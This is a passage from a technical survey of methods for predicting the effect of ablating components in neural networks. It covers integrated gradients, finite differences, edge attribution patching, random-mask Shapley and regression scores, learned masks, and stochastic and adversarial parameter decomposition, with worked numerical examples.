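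Whether an eigenvalue is exactly zero matters little for predicting an ablation. Suppose the two-weight network had an eigenvalue of 0.01 along $(1,-1)$ at $a=b=2$. The loss along that direction would be about $0.01s^2+\tfrac12s^4$, and the two terms are equal at $s\approx0.14$. At $s=2$, where the second weight reaches zero, the quadratic term is 0.04 and the quartic term is 8, so the quadratic estimate would be about 200 times too small. A researcher can check for this by stopping a removal halfway and comparing the increase in loss with the increase after full removal. The halfway increase is a quarter of the final one if the rise is purely quadratic, and a sixteenth if it is purely quartic.

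### Measured loss along nearly flat directions

Few papers seem to have measured the loss over long distances along directions with zero curvature. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. Their method takes a step within the space of nearly flat directions, takes a few gradient steps to restore the original outputs, and recomputes the flat directions as the weights move. They note that moving along a direction with an eigenvalue of zero can still change the loss through higher-order terms.

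This drift was measured in a small recurrent network that stores three binary values. With steps of length 0.3 and no correction, the loss at the end of the walk was 6.6 times the original. Twelve corrective steps after each move reduced this to 3.6 times. Shortening the steps limited the rise in loss better than adding more correction did, as one would expect if the loss rises faster than in proportion to step length. With long steps, the loss in some walks grew uncontrollably unless the flat directions were recomputed often.

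These results confirm that local flatness does not extend indefinitely, but they do not show that the rise in loss is quartic, because the walks take many steps and some of the directions counted as flat have small positive eigenvalues. Measuring the loss after a single straight step, at several step lengths, would distinguish quartic from quadratic growth.

Huang and colleagues also applied the method to an image transformer with 22 million weights, changing the weights to make the internal activations as different as possible from the original ones. The weights moved by only 1.3 percent of their total length, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1 percentage point. Yet the new activations were less similar to the original ones than those of seven other trained models were. Two networks with nearly the same outputs could therefore respond quite differently when the same head is removed.

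Removing a head also moves the weights farther than that entire walk. One head of this model has 24,576 output weights. If they are of typical size, zeroing them moves the weight vector by about 3 percent of its length, in a straight line and without correction along the way.

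## Integrating gradients along the path of removal, and finite differences

The gradient at the intact network gives the slope of the loss only at the start of a removal. A researcher can also take gradients partway through. If $\delta$ is the weight change that removes the component, then

$$L(w+\delta)-L(w)=\int_0^1 \nabla L(w+t\delta)^\top\delta\,dt .$$

In words, the loss change is the average slope along the line from the intact network to the ablated one. This is true for a step of any length and doesn't require a zero gradient, positive curvature or a Hessian. It also works for ReLU networks, because the slope is normally undefined only at isolated kinks, which add nothing to the integral.

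Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to explain how inputs affect a network's output. The method replaces the integral with a sum. For an ablation, it divides the removal into $K$ equal intervals and runs one forward and one backward pass with the gate at the midpoint of each. The estimate is minus the average of the $K$ gate derivatives, because removal lowers the gate by 1.

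In the logistic example with $b=0$ and $c=6$, the quadratic estimate was 0.059 and the true change was 0.691. The midpoint rule with five points uses the gradient at gate values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, where the loss rises at rates of 0.027, 0.089, 0.285, 0.851 and 2.126 as the gate closes. These rates average 0.675, which is 2 percent below the true change. Ten points give 0.687.

The integral also resolves the disagreement in the two-weight network at $a=b=2$, where the quadratic estimate was 8 for zeroing one weight and 32 for zeroing both. Five midpoints give 8 and 8.16, and the true change is 8 for both. For the ReLU neuron that switches on 60 percent of the way through a removal, the five slopes are 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5, and their average is the correct 2. This exact match is partly luck, because the kink falls exactly between two intervals, and four midpoints would give 2.5.

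Integrating gradients along a component's own path of removal isn't needed to predict a single ablation, because running the ablated network takes less computation. The same is true of Zhang and Wang's multi-step estimate. Integration is useful for other purposes, such as dividing the loss change among the weights of a head or finding where along the path the damage occurs.

### Finite differences

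A finite difference estimates a slope from the loss at two settings, as $\big(L(1-h)-L(1)\big)/h$ for a gate lowered by $h$. A full ablation is the finite difference with the largest possible step, $h=1$. Smaller steps are partial ablations. They need only forward passes, and they show where the quadratic estimate starts to fail. In the same logistic example:

| Share of component removed | Quadratic estimate | Measured loss change |
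|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.019 | 0.046 |
| 75% | 0.036 | 0.199 |
| 100% | 0.059 | 0.691 |

Very small steps magnify rounding errors, which may also have affected the curvature estimates for Qwen3-8B. If each loss value can be off by $\epsilon$, the slope can be off by $2\epsilon/h$ and the curvature by $4\epsilon/h^2$. Suppose the component's loss is part of a total between 1 and 2, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds by up to $6\times10^{-8}$. With $h=0.001$, rounding alone can change the curvature estimate by 0.24, more than twice the true curvature of 0.089 at the intact gate. With $h=0.1$, rounding is negligible and the higher-order terms cause an error of only about 3 percent. Rounding inside the network's layers adds to these errors, so it is sensible to check that estimates from several step sizes agree.

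### Smoothed Hessians for ReLU networks

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, in *SmoothHess*, a 2023 paper on interactions between input features, recover some of the curvature that the Hessian of a ReLU network misses. They blur the network's output $f$ with a Gaussian and take the Hessian of the blurred function, using the identity

$$\nabla^2 f_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\delta\,\nabla f(x+\delta)^\top\big],$$

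where $f_\sigma$ is the blurred function and $\delta$ is a random displacement with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. If the slope tends to be higher on one side of $x$ than on the other, the displacement and the gradient are correlated, and that correlation measures the curvature. The method needs only gradients.

For the neuron whose input moves from −3 to 2, blurring that input with $\sigma=3$ gives a quadratic estimate of 1.80, close to the true change of 2. With $\sigma=1$ the estimate is 0.06. As with SoftPlus, the blur has to be about as wide as the step.

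Torop and colleagues tested how well their approximation predicts a class logit of a CIFAR-10 network on randomly changed images. For images within a distance of 1 from the original, the mean squared error was 5.0 for the plain gradient, 0.49 for the blurred gradient and 0.12 for the blurred gradient and Hessian together, so most of the improvement came from blurring the gradient. A SoftPlus version with both terms had an error of 0.25.

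These are averages over random directions, but an ablation moves in one particular direction. When image changes of length 1 were instead chosen to make the classifier fail, adding the Hessian to the blurred gradient made the attack slightly weaker. With the Hessian, 4.5 percent of the images were still classified correctly, compared with none for the blurred gradient alone.

This method also has a geometric problem when used for ablations. In $d$ dimensions, it sets $\sigma$ to about $r/\sqrt d$ to cover points at distance $r$. In a 768-dimensional activation, a typical sample then moves only about $r/28$ along the direction of the ablation, so few samples reach a kink that lies far along it. Blurring only the component's gate avoids this, but one could then use the same gradients to compute the integral directly. Blurring the gates of all heads together would be more promising, and for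 BERT would give a 144-by-144 matrix of interactions.

### Interpolating the whole input

Integration saves computation when many components share the same path. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, which blends the token embeddings of two prompts. If $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the embeddings of the original and altered prompts, the score for the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

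$$(\tilde a_u-a_u)^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \nabla_v L\Big(\tilde x+\tfrac km(x-\tilde x)\Big),$$

where $a_u$ and $\tilde a_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. With $m=5$, five forward and backward passes on blended prompts, plus the runs that record the activations, score all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small.

These scores don't measure the effect of patching one edge at a time, because all the activations change together along the path. Suppose switching prompts changes two activations $a$ and $b$ from 2 to 0, and the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-4)^2$. Replacing either activation alone raises the loss by 8, and so does replacing both. Moving them together splits that 8 equally, so each scores 4. Now suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(a+b-4)^2$. Replacing either alone raises it by 2, a quarter as much as before, but replacing both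 still raises it by 8, and each again scores 4.

Another discrepancy arises inside the network, because multiplying the average gradient by the total change in an activation gives the correct integral only if the activation changes at a constant rate. The embeddings change at a constant rate, but Janiak and colleagues found that later activations often barely change and then jump. The gradient at the jump should then get far more weight than the others.

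The sum also samples one end of each interval instead of the middle. For the logistic gate, this puts the five points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the estimate falls from 0.675 to 0.422. Hanna and colleagues found that three steps were enough to produce good circuits, although they note that Sundararajan and co-authors recommended 20 to 300 for an error within 5 percent. They suggest that three may be enough because circuit finding does not need an accurate integral. Averaging the gradients at the two original prompts, with no blending, did about as well on five of six tasks. For the logistic gate, that average is 1.51, more than twice the true change.

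Their comparison with real patching supports this explanation. EAP-IG did not consistently predict the effects of patching single edges more accurately than the gradient term alone. Its scores had a higher Pearson correlation with the measured effects, above 0.8 on every task, but its ranking of all edges was worse. It did better mainly among the 50 or so edges that matter most for a circuit.

Unlike the gradient term alone, EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence from the intact model as its loss, because the gradients on blended prompts are not zero.

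Other methods change one layer at a time. Guo and Sheridan describe the score from *Self-Attention Attribution* as a sum of gradients taken while a whole layer's attention is scaled from zero to its full value. The heads in a layer still share a path, so this does not isolate their separate effects either. With 12 steps per layer, it would take 144 backward passes for BERT, as many as there are heads to ablate.

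### Saturation and the choice of path

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the gradient for an edge in the indirect-object task was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. They argue that this saturation makes the scores unreliable. A flat stretch should add almost nothing to the integral, since the loss barely changes there, so it is not in itself an error. But it uses up sample points, which is a real problem when there are only five.

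Their method replaces the straight line with a path that follows the gradient. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the altered prompt. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, with 2.5 percent of the edges kept, the circuit from the new path preserved 80.1 percent of the model's performance, compared with 62.4 percent for EAP-IG and 56.9 percent for the gradient term alone. The runs took 232.5, 49.7 and 12.6 seconds, respectively. On the greater-than task, all three methods preserved more than 96 percent.

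This result shows that the method finds a better circuit, but not that it better predicts the effect of an ablation. Each step in the published algorithm has length 1, so five steps cover a distance of at most 5, and the path need not end at the replacement activation. The score also multiplies the average gradient along this bent path by the straight-line change, so it does not estimate the integral along either the bent path or the straight line.

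### How stable the resulting circuits are

Circuits found with integrated gradients can change when the data or the method changes slightly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured on many prompts the exact effect of patching each edge of GPT-2 Small. An edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. The gradient term often varied by more than its average size.

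They describe the extra variation as noise from the approximation. But the gradient term has a smaller average and a smaller spread than the exact effect, and the ratio of spread to average rises because the average shrinks more. Averaging over prompts reduces the variation. If the spread equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10 percent of the mean.

The larger problem comes from choosing a small set of edges near a cutoff. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts and repeated EAP-IG, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index (the number of edges they share divided by the number in at least one of the two) of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72 percent of their edges.

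The choice of path can matter even more. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, blending the inputs gave a circuit of 16 edges and blending the activations gave one of 17. Their reported overlaps with a third circuit imply that the two share at most four edges, yet each disagreed with the full model on 20 percent of prompts. On the indirect-object task, every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts. None explained its behaviour well, so those results are harder to interpret.

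### Correcting estimates with a few real ablations

In their October 2026 paper on attribution patching, Zhang and colleagues run 256 real patches per layer. They sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and patch eight random neurons from each. The remaining 192 patches go to the neurons with the largest estimates. They then correct the estimates for unpatched neurons by the median error of the 64 randomly chosen ones.

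The sample has to be random. Using the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates as the correction nearly doubled the average error on two of three tasks, because neurons with large effects have unusual errors.

Rounding could cause a shared error, because every measured effect subtracts the same score for the intact model, and an error in that score shifts all the effects equally. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the final step, from the last activations to the logits, in 64-bit arithmetic and refitted the correction with the new values. The refitted correction reduced the error by 16 to 25 percent, almost as much as before, so rounding in the final step explains little of the shared error. Rounding in the earlier layers could still contribute, because they ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

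The next table compares methods on three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute measured effects. In the second and third rows, the researchers improved the estimates for only 256 neurons and kept the gradient term for the rest.

| Method | Error, indirect object | Seconds per layer | Error, verb agreement | Seconds per layer |
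|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient term | 1.474% | 0.29 | 1.404% | 0.29 |
| Curvature term added | 1.321% | 18.69 | 1.029% | 18.76 |
| Gradients integrated at 4 points | 1.313% | 73.76 | 0.924% | 73.33 |
| Largest estimates measured | 1.292% | 2.61 | 0.909% | 1.67 |
| 256 measured, others corrected | 0.952% | 2.69 | 0.723% | 1.64 |
| Every neuron measured | 0% | 125.24 | 0% | 69.23 |

The first row shows that the gradient term is already accurate for single neurons, whose patches are small steps. The table also tests the quadratic estimate indirectly. Integrating at eight points instead of four gave the same errors, so the integrals had probably converged on the true effects of the 256 neurons. If so, the curvature term removed about 95 percent of the gradient term's error on those neurons in the indirect-object task and 78 percent in the agreement task. But computing it took about seven to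 eleven times as long as measuring the largest effects directly, which gave a lower error.

Whether the correction saves time depends on the task. On the indirect-object task, the correction took 2.08 seconds per layer to bring the error below 1 percent, while measuring the neurons with the largest estimates took 16.37 seconds. On verb agreement, measuring 32 neurons was enough and took a third as long as the correction. On factual completion, the correction left an error of 1.20 percent, above the 1 percent target.

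Corrections learned on one set of prompts can also fail on another. A correction improves an estimate only if it has the same sign as the estimate's average error and is less than twice as large. For attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B on the indirect-object task, the learned corrections raised the error of the average effects by 52 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured heads mostly on prompts where the gradient term was large. Where the corrections did help, it took roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts for them to save as much computation as learning them had used.

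They also tried using curvature instead of real patches to correct the average effects of heads. This reduced the error on factual completion by 46 percent, compared with 75 to 79 percent for corrections from real patches. They estimated each head's curvature by multiplying the Hessian by vectors of random signs, which adds noise from the head's interactions with all the others. For a typical head in Qwen3-8B, the square root of the summed squares of those interactions was 77 times the head's own curvature. Even exact values of each head's own curvature would therefore be little help in predicting the effect of removing many heads together.

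### When to run every ablation

Measuring the effect of removing each attention head is usually practical. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 patches on Qwen3-8B in 14 seconds on short prompts. At that rate, patching all 1,152 heads takes about 10 seconds per prompt, or 17 minutes for 100 prompts. One Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 patches, so computing a separate curvature term for each head would be much slower than removing the head.

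Neurons take longer, at 53 to 125 seconds per layer, so all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B would take 37 to 88 minutes for one prompt. This is reasonable for a few prompts or a few layers, but a study of hundreds of prompts needs estimates, preferably checked against some real ablations.

The number of edges grows quickly with model size. Méloux and colleagues count two forward passes per edge and prompt, but one run of the intact model per prompt can serve for all edges, so testing every edge in GPT-2 Small takes about 32,500 passes per prompt. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 2.2 million edges according to *EAP-GP*. For a model of that size, gradient scores are a practical way to choose which edges to test.

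Ablating groups of components takes even longer. At the rate measured for Qwen3-8B, ablating every pair of heads would take about 1.6 hours per prompt, and ablating every group of three would take nearly 26 days.

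## Estimating ablation effects with random masks

A large model has too many groups of components to ablate every one, so a researcher can ablate a random sample of groups instead. A mask is a list of gate values between 0 and 1, one per component. The researcher draws many random masks, runs the network under each one, and estimates each component's importance from the measured losses. This method does not use a Taylor expansion of the loss at the intact network, so flatness there is not a problem.

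### Two redundant components

Suppose components $A$ and $B$ do the same job, and the loss is 0 if at least one of them works and 1 if both are removed. Removing either one alone doesn't change the loss, so single ablations give each component a score of 0. Adding these scores wrongly predicts that removing both won't change the loss either.

A quadratic estimate may or may not detect the redundancy. Two losses that fit this description are

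$$(1-m_A)(1-m_B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(0,\;1-m_A-m_B),$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the gates. For the first, the off-diagonal Hessian entry at the intact network is 1, and the quadratic estimate for removing both is exactly 1. For the second, every derivative there is zero, so the estimate is 0. Masks made only of zeros and ones give the same results for both losses, because the two differ only under partial ablation.

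The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total rise in loss between the components. A component's Shapley value is the average rise in loss from removing it when all the components are removed one at a time in a random order. If $A$ is removed first, the loss doesn't change, and removing $B$ then raises the loss by 1. The other order reverses this, so each component has a Shapley value of ½.

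For two components, the Shapley value of each is the increase in loss from removing it alone plus half of the interaction between them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports a case with partial redundancy. A small language model gave probability 0.547 to the bracket that closes "< u , v". Removing one small piece of its weights lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The corresponding increases in loss are 1.24, 0.81 and 2.48. The interaction is the amount by which the joint increase exceeds the sum of the separate ones, which is 0.42, so the Shapley values are 1.45 and 1.02.

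Independent random masks give a similar kind of score. Removing $A$ matters only when $B$ is already off, so if each component stays on with probability $q$, the average effect of removing $A$ is $1-q$. This is 0.5 when masks remove half the components and 0.1 when they remove a tenth. As $q$ approaches 1, the score approaches the single-ablation result of 0. Averaging over $q$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, 0.5.

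A mask score is the average effect of removing a component from many partly ablated versions of the network, while a single ablation measures the effect of removing it from the intact network. The two can differ, so neither can be used in place of the other. Suppose removing either of two components alone raises the loss by 1, but removing both leaves it unchanged. In either order, the first removal raises the loss by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so each component has a Shapley value of 0 but a single-ablation effect of 1.

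### Regressing performance on masks

Kolawole, Dery and colleagues (2024), in *Everybody Prune Now*, use random masks to prune language models on hardware without enough memory for a backward pass. Their method, Bonsai, removes attention heads and neurons in several rounds. To remove a fraction $p$ of the model, it first ranks the modules in each layer by a cheap score, such as weight size times activation size. The modules outside the bottom $2p$ stay on throughout the round. Bonsai then draws masks that switch off about half of the rest, with higher-scoring modules more likely to stay on, and measures the model's performance $U_k$ under each mask $\alpha_k$. Finally, it fits

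$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta\; \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n \big(U_k - \beta^\top\alpha_k\big)^2 + \gamma\lVert\beta\rVert$$

and deletes the modules with the lowest coefficients $\hat\beta_i$.

Llama-2 7B has about 70,000 candidate modules per round, and Bonsai uses at most about 1,000 masks, so infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the measurements. The penalty $\gamma\lVert\beta\rVert$ selects a set with small values.

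The main objection to random masks is sampling noise. Suppose a module is on in half of $n$ masks, and the loss varies between masks with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between its average loss when off and when on has a standard error of about $2\sigma/\sqrt n$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1,000 masks, this is 0.03, larger than the effect of most heads or neurons. Reducing it to 0.005 would take 40,000 masks. Ablating one module on fixed examples takes one run and has no such noise, so masks save computation only if a rough ranking is enough. With more masks than modules, a regression can subtract the separate effects of the other modules, but their interactions still add noise.

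Bonsai reduces this noise by pairing each mask with its complement, which swaps on and off among the modules open to removal. To see why this helps, write each gate as $s_i = \pm1$ and expand the loss as

$$L(s) = c + \sum_i a_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}s_is_j + \dots$$

Flipping every sign in $s$ leaves the products $s_is_j$ unchanged, so their terms cancel in $L(s)-L(-s)$. Pairwise interactions between modules therefore add no noise to the estimates of $a_i$, though three-way interactions still do.

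The next table shows the perplexity of Llama-2 7B on Wikipedia text after Bonsai removed half of the model, with no fine-tuning. The intact model's perplexity is 5.11.

| How modules were chosen | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Cheap score alone | 405.7 |
| Random masks without the regression | 146.6 |
| Regression on 200 masks | 61.6 |
| Regression on 1,000 masks | 22.1 |

With 50 masks, the pruned model gave no usable output. The regression clearly helps, but the large gain from 200 to 1,000 masks means the coefficients were still very noisy at 200 and may still be noisy at 1,000. The results come from deleting a whole set of modules together, so they do not show how accurate any one coefficient is. Fitting perplexity rather than loss could add to the noise. Losses of 3 and 6 correspond to perplexities of 20 and 403, so a few masks that nearly destroy the model could dominate a least-squares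 fit.

After fine-tuning, a Llama-1 model pruned by Bonsai had a perplexity of 10.92, compared with 11.60 and 16.41 for two gradient-based methods. Kolawole and colleagues attribute the lower perplexity to Bonsai's direct exploration of smaller models. The methods also differed in their fine-tuning data, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether masks or gradients predict ablation damage better.

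### Shapley values for image filters

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimate Shapley values for all the filters of an image network. If $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the filters in $S$ work, the value of filter $i$ among $n$ filters is

$$\phi_i = \frac1n\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} .$$

The binomial coefficient gives every size of $S$ the same total weight. The formula is the only one that divides all of the performance among the filters, gives 0 to a filter that never changes performance, gives equal values to interchangeable filters, and is additive, meaning that a filter's value under the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its values under each. The filters in the redundancy example split the performance evenly because they are interchangeable.

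The sum has far too many terms to compute, so they sample random orders of removal. They use mean ablation, which keeps the average signal to later layers the same. To save computation, they keep sampling only the filters whose confidence interval still contains the $k$th-largest value, since it is not yet clear whether those belong in the top $k$. On SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling took around 100,000 samples per filter, while this method took fewer than 10,000 for most filters. Its values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

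Even 10,000 samples for each of 2,976 filters requires about 30 million evaluations, compared with 2,976 for removing each filter once. Ghorbani and Zou cut the number of evaluations by almost another factor of ten by stopping each removal sequence once performance falls below a threshold and counting the remaining filters' effects in that sequence as zero.

In Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The method evidently finds filters that matter, but random filters are easy to beat. A comparison with filters ranked by single ablations would better test whether the extra evaluations are worthwhile.

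The early stopping also points to a problem with heavy masking. Shapley values give as much weight to networks with 90 percent of their filters missing as to networks with 10 percent missing, but a heavily damaged network produces activations unlike any in normal use and may not work at all. Suppose a network fails once any 5 percent of its filters are gone. Two redundant filters are both removed before the network fails in only 0.25 percent of removal orders, so each scores about 0.001 instead of ½, and the Shapley value is almost as poor as a single ablation at revealing their redundancy.

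Masks that remove fewer components keep the activations closer to normal, but they rarely remove both members of a redundant pair. Among 1,000 independent masks that each switch off 5 percent of the components, a given pair is off together in about two or three. Mean ablation and Bonsai's small pruning rounds also disrupt the activations less, but neither solves this problem.

### Learning a mask by gradient descent

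A researcher can search for one good mask instead of sampling masks and scoring components afterwards. The goal is usually to keep the loss low with as few components as possible. Gradient descent cannot adjust a gate that can only be 0 or 1, so the researcher has to use a continuous version of the gate during the search.

Hard concrete gates, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in 2018, are a common choice. Each gate has a trainable number $a$. At every step, the computer draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets

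$$s = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+a}{\tau}\right), \qquad m = \min\big(1,\max(0,\,1.2s-0.1)\big).$$

If we stretch $s$ slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clip it to that range, the gate can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. With $a=0$ and $\tau=2/3$, each of these values occurs 17 percent of the time, and otherwise the gate is partly open. Since the randomness is in $u$, the gradient of the loss can pass through $s$ to $a$. A penalty on the probability that the gate is above zero pushes unneeded gates to close. Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush proposed in 2021, uses such gates on the weights of a frozen language model to find a small subnetwork that can do a given task. *Causal Head Gating* likewise learns gates for attention heads.

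A learned mask shows which components suffice together, but not how much damage removing each one does. The search keeps one component of the redundant pair and drops the other, and which one it keeps may depend only on the random seed. It drops both components of the cancelling pair.

Partial gate values can also mislead. With the loss $\max(0, 1-m_A-m_B)$, setting both gates to 0.5 gives a loss of 0, so the mask looks perfect, but rounding both gates down raises the loss to 1. Researchers can check for this by rounding the gates and measuring the loss again. But this check does not show whether restoring some of the dropped components would break the network, as it would with the cancelling pair.

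### Decomposing weights under random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* requires the output to be preserved under many partial ablations, not just one mask. It replaces Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, the method from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. That method writes the network's weights as a sum of components. On each input, it uses gradients to estimate which components matter, keeps the top $k$, and trains the components so that these $k$ alone reproduce the output.

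There were three reasons for the change. Each component took as much memory as the whole network. The method worked only for a narrow range of settings, and $k$ had to be chosen before anyone knew how many components an input used. Finally, gradient attributions often poorly approximate the effect of removing a component.

The newer method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, each the product of a column vector $U_c$ and a row vector $V_c^\top$. For each input, a small trained network predicts a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. The computer then draws $r_c$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and runs the network with

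$$m_c = g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top .$$

A subcomponent's strength can take any value from its importance up to 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 always stays fully on, and one with importance 0 can be completely ablated. Training keeps the output close to the original, makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights, and penalises high importances. The importances therefore fall until further partial ablation would change the output.

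The table shows how this criterion and the earlier ones treat the two pairs of components.

| Method | Redundant pair | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |
| Learned mask | Keeps one | Keeps neither |
| All partial ablations must be harmless | One important | Both important |

Running every subcomponent at a random strength makes the training loss noisy, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* adds a second loss that masks one layer at a time. The paper finds that one random mask per training step is enough.

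The tests used small networks whose mechanisms were mostly known in advance. One compresses 5 input features into 2 dimensions, so the correct decomposition has one subcomponent per feature. Another compresses 40 features into 10 dimensions. In both, the new method's subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 1.000 with the correct directions, and their lengths were within about 1 percent of the correct ones. The older method had made them about 10 percent too short. When an identity matrix was inserted in the middle of these networks, the new method still found the expected subcomponents, but the older one failed.

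The two methods disagreed most clearly on a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. The older method split the network's output matrix into about 100 components, one per function, while the new one found a single mechanism of rank 50. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes the earlier result to a badly chosen $k$. The new method is also sensitive to a setting, because too strong a penalty on importance splits the output matrix into roughly 100 components as well. The new method changed the attributions, the choice of $k$ and the shape of the components together, so its success does not show how much of the earlier trouble came from gradients.

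### Worst-case masks in a language model

In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found that random masks were too weak a test. Suppose 10,000 unimportant subcomponents each change a logit by 0.001, half raising it and half lowering it. Under random partial ablation, the changes mostly cancel and the logit typically moves by 0.03, but removing only the subcomponents that raise the logit lowers it by 5.

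Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also trains against the most damaging masks found by gradient ascent. It never lowers a gate below its predicted importance. It produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model used an average of 205 at each text position. The table gives the average loss per token under different masks.

| Mask | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
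| All subcomponents on | 2.72 |
| Random partial ablation | 2.84 |
| Every subcomponent with importance 0 removed | 2.94 |
| Predicted importances used as gate values | 2.99 |
| Importances rounded to 0 or 1 at 0.5 | 3.02 |

Partial mask values make little difference here, since rounding them changes the loss by at most 0.05. But removing everything the method classifies as unimportant raises the loss by 0.23. The original model had already reached this higher loss after 12 percent of its training computation, so the removed parts do matter.

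Worst-case masks did much more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an unrestricted search can combine thousands of tiny, unrelated effects, as in the logit example. They use the same worst-case settings for every text in a batch to make it harder for the search to exploit the noise on any one text. How much robustness an explanation needs is still an open question.

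They also object to choosing a replacement activation for a removed component, and say that masking weights avoids this choice. But setting a subcomponent's gate to 0 replaces its output with zero, so the method still uses zero ablation.

The importances can also help to group subcomponents into larger mechanisms. In the informal report *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner found that grouping subcomponents that were important on the same inputs recovered known groups better than grouping them by similarity under the Fisher matrix. Mayner had expected Fisher similarity to work best.

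Bushnaq and colleagues also tested learned masks on the language model. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for small sets of subcomponents that preserve this prediction, with and without masks that weaken the other subcomponents, either at random or in the most damaging way. The table shows the probability of "her" for two of these sets.

| Search | Subcomponents kept | Learned mask | Random masks | Worst-case mask |
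|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |
| Random and worst-case masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", and they give it a higher probability than the whole model does. This is partly because the objective rewards a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the original probability, so the search can drop subcomponents that support other words. A third search, which used only random masks, kept 14 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" again fell below 0.0005 in the worst case.

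Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that most masks learned without a worst-case test probably give unfaithful explanations. The worst-case result alone is not conclusive, because the search can alter nearly the whole network when only six subcomponents are protected. Their bracket example is stronger evidence because it involves an ordinary ablation. When they kept only the 158 subcomponents selected for predicting the closing bracket, removing those that carry the second attention layer's output left the bracket's probability at about 1. Removing the same subcomponents from the intact model lowered it from 0.547 to 0.015.
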